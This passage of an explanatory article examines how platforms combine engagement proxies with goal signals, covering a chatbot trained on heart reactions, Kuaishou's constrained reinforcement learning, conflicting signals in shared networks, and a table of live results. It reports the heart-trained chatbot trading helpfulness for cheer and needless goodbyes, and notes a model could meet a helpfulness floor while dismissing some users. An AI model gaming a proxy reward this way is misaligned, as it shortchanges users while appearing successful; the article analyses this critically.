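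The goodbyes probably explain little of the 28% increase in hearts. If another 2.1% of messages contained "bye" and each was twice as likely to get a heart, hearts would rise by only about 2%. Most of the increase probably came from the chatbot's more cheerful tone. The largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

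Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were associated with retention. Among new users, a first-day heart rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. But friendly users may be more likely both to leave hearts and to come back, and the researchers report no retention results from the live test. Training raised the heart rate from 0.100% to 0.128%, which at this rate would raise the odds of retention by only about 0.02%, even if hearts did cause people to return.

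Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average score from the model that predicted hearts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in heart reactions in live tests. This shows only that the model could predict hearts, and none of the ten versions had trained directly on its scores. Han and colleagues also found that the model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

They considered the version with a weight of 0.1 a good balance. The test didn't measure how much users benefited overall, so they had to judge how much helpfulness to give up for hearts.

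### Floors

To prevent needless goodbyes, Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer is also very helpful. This helpfulness threshold would have to apply to each answer. A threshold of 1.4 on the average score would rule out the version with the highest weight and accept the one with a weight of 0.1, but a model could still meet it by giving excellent answers to most people and saying goodbye to the rest.

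A floor on purchases works like a weight that adjusts itself. While sales are above the minimum, extra purchases have no weight and the shop can concentrate on clicks. When sales fall to the minimum, purchases get just enough weight to keep them there. If the shop can send different messages to different customers, its best choice under a floor of 1.0 purchases per 100 is a half-and-half mixture of A and C, which is never the only best choice under a weighted sum.

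Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, tried something close to a floor. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation* (2022) sets long-term watch time as the main goal, on the condition that the system also does well on responses such as shares and downloads. Training has two stages:

1. Train a separate policy for each of these other responses.
2. Train the main policy to maximise watch time while staying close to the policies from stage 1.

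The second stage roughly maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{watch time}]-\sum_k\lambda_k\,\text{distance}(\pi,\pi_k),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the policy trained for response $k$ and $\lambda_k$ sets how strongly it pulls on the main policy $\pi$. Separate training helps with rare responses, because the far more common watch-time signal can't swamp them. But staying close to a policy that gets many shares doesn't guarantee any particular number of shares, so the method is softer than a true floor, and someone still has to choose how strong each pull should be.

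*Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Xue and colleagues, 2023) reports that its method beat the alternatives on both watch time and interactions in live tests. This is good evidence that Kuaishou didn't have to sacrifice one for the other. It doesn't show that viewers were more satisfied, because all the signals measure engagement. A company can set a floor only on signals it measures, and clickbait does well on many of those that are easiest to record.

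### Signals that compete inside one model

Combining signals can also cause problems during prediction, before the system chooses anything. Platforms often predict several signals with one neural network whose first layers are shared, as Teads does. Sharing layers helps when the signals depend on similar things, but when they conflict, training on one signal can worsen predictions of another.

A network with a single shared number $z$ is enough to show the problem. Suppose it predicts clicks best when $z=1$ and satisfaction best when $z=0$, and that its error on each record is the squared distance from the better value. With 1,000 click records for every survey answer, training settles at

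$$z=\frac{1000\times1+1\times0}{1001}\approx0.999,$$

and the survey answers have almost no influence. If the designers give the two signals equal weight, training settles at 0.5, and both predictions are worse than those of separate models.

Christakopoulou and colleagues faced a similar imbalance on a large commercial platform. Only about 2% of users who saw a satisfaction survey answered it, so the platform had roughly one answer for every few thousand records of engagement. One branch of their network chose recommendations, and another predicted how satisfied each user would be. The satisfaction branch used the shared descriptions of users and items, but the researchers blocked its errors from changing them, so the few survey answers couldn't disrupt the recommendation branch.

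This protects the recommendations more than the satisfaction predictions. If the shared layers don't represent something that makes viewers regret a video, the satisfaction branch can't recover it. The share of a video watched doesn't reliably reveal such regret. In more than 2 million interactions with survey answers, people who finished the same share of an item often gave it very different ratings. The design partly compensates by including predicted satisfaction in the reward for recommendations, which gives the shared layers some training signal about satisfaction.

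The live test compared this system with one that rewarded only engagement. Christakopoulou and colleagues report a significant increase in satisfying experiences and a decrease in unsatisfying ones. Likes also rose, and dislikes and dismissals fell, although the researchers had not explicitly optimised for any of them. These changes are more persuasive than the satisfaction results because they don't depend on the surveys that supplied the training signal.

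Other platforms also have far fewer satisfaction signals than behavioural ones. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports that most methods still struggle to align the two, especially when a system learns continually from new data.

### Where adding a signal helped

| System | Signal added | Data on the goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
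| Spotify | First days of listening | 60-day records for past shows | Substantial live gain |
| *Boston Globe* | Six months of payments and reading | Several years of past revenue | Beat early revenue alone, on reweighted records |
| Taobao | Predicted clicks and purchases | Four-day sales for each shopper | Sales +0.36% |
| ShareChat | New weights on nine signals | Retention, too noisy to use directly | Retention up on one platform of two |
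| Google, 2022 | Variety or home-page returns | Five months of visits | More visits |
| Google, surveys | Predicted satisfaction | About 2% of surveys answered | More satisfaction and likes |
| Meta | Predicted hearts | Retention of past users, not used in training | More hearts, lower helpfulness |
| Kuaishou | Shares, downloads and other responses | Watch time, itself a proxy | More watch time and interactions |

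Most of the successful additions were closely connected to the goal. Days of listening are part of 60-day listening, and a home-page return is part of visiting often. Others, such as clicks at Taobao, came with enough data for the company to estimate their value. Meta's hearts had neither advantage. They were rare and were only correlated with retention, and the researchers chose their weight by trying a few values.

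How a company uses goal data seems to matter more than how much it has. The same early payments were available for the *Boston Globe* policies that failed and those that succeeded, but the successful ones also used older records to predict later revenue from those payments. Google's few survey answers were useful because a model used them to predict answers for millions of other interactions. Adding only the actual answers to the reward would have changed very little.

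The table probably makes combined rewards look better than they are, because companies are more likely to publish a method that succeeded in its live test than one that failed. Few of the tests compared the combination with both the goal alone and the proxy alone, which is necessary to measure the value of combining them. Spotify's researchers made that comparison only in simulation, and the *Boston Globe*'s researchers made it only on reweighted records.

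Several of the tests were also short. ShareChat's lasted two weeks, Taobao's 41 days and Spotify's two months, so they may have ended too early to show a reversal like the one in Facebook's two-year clickbait test.
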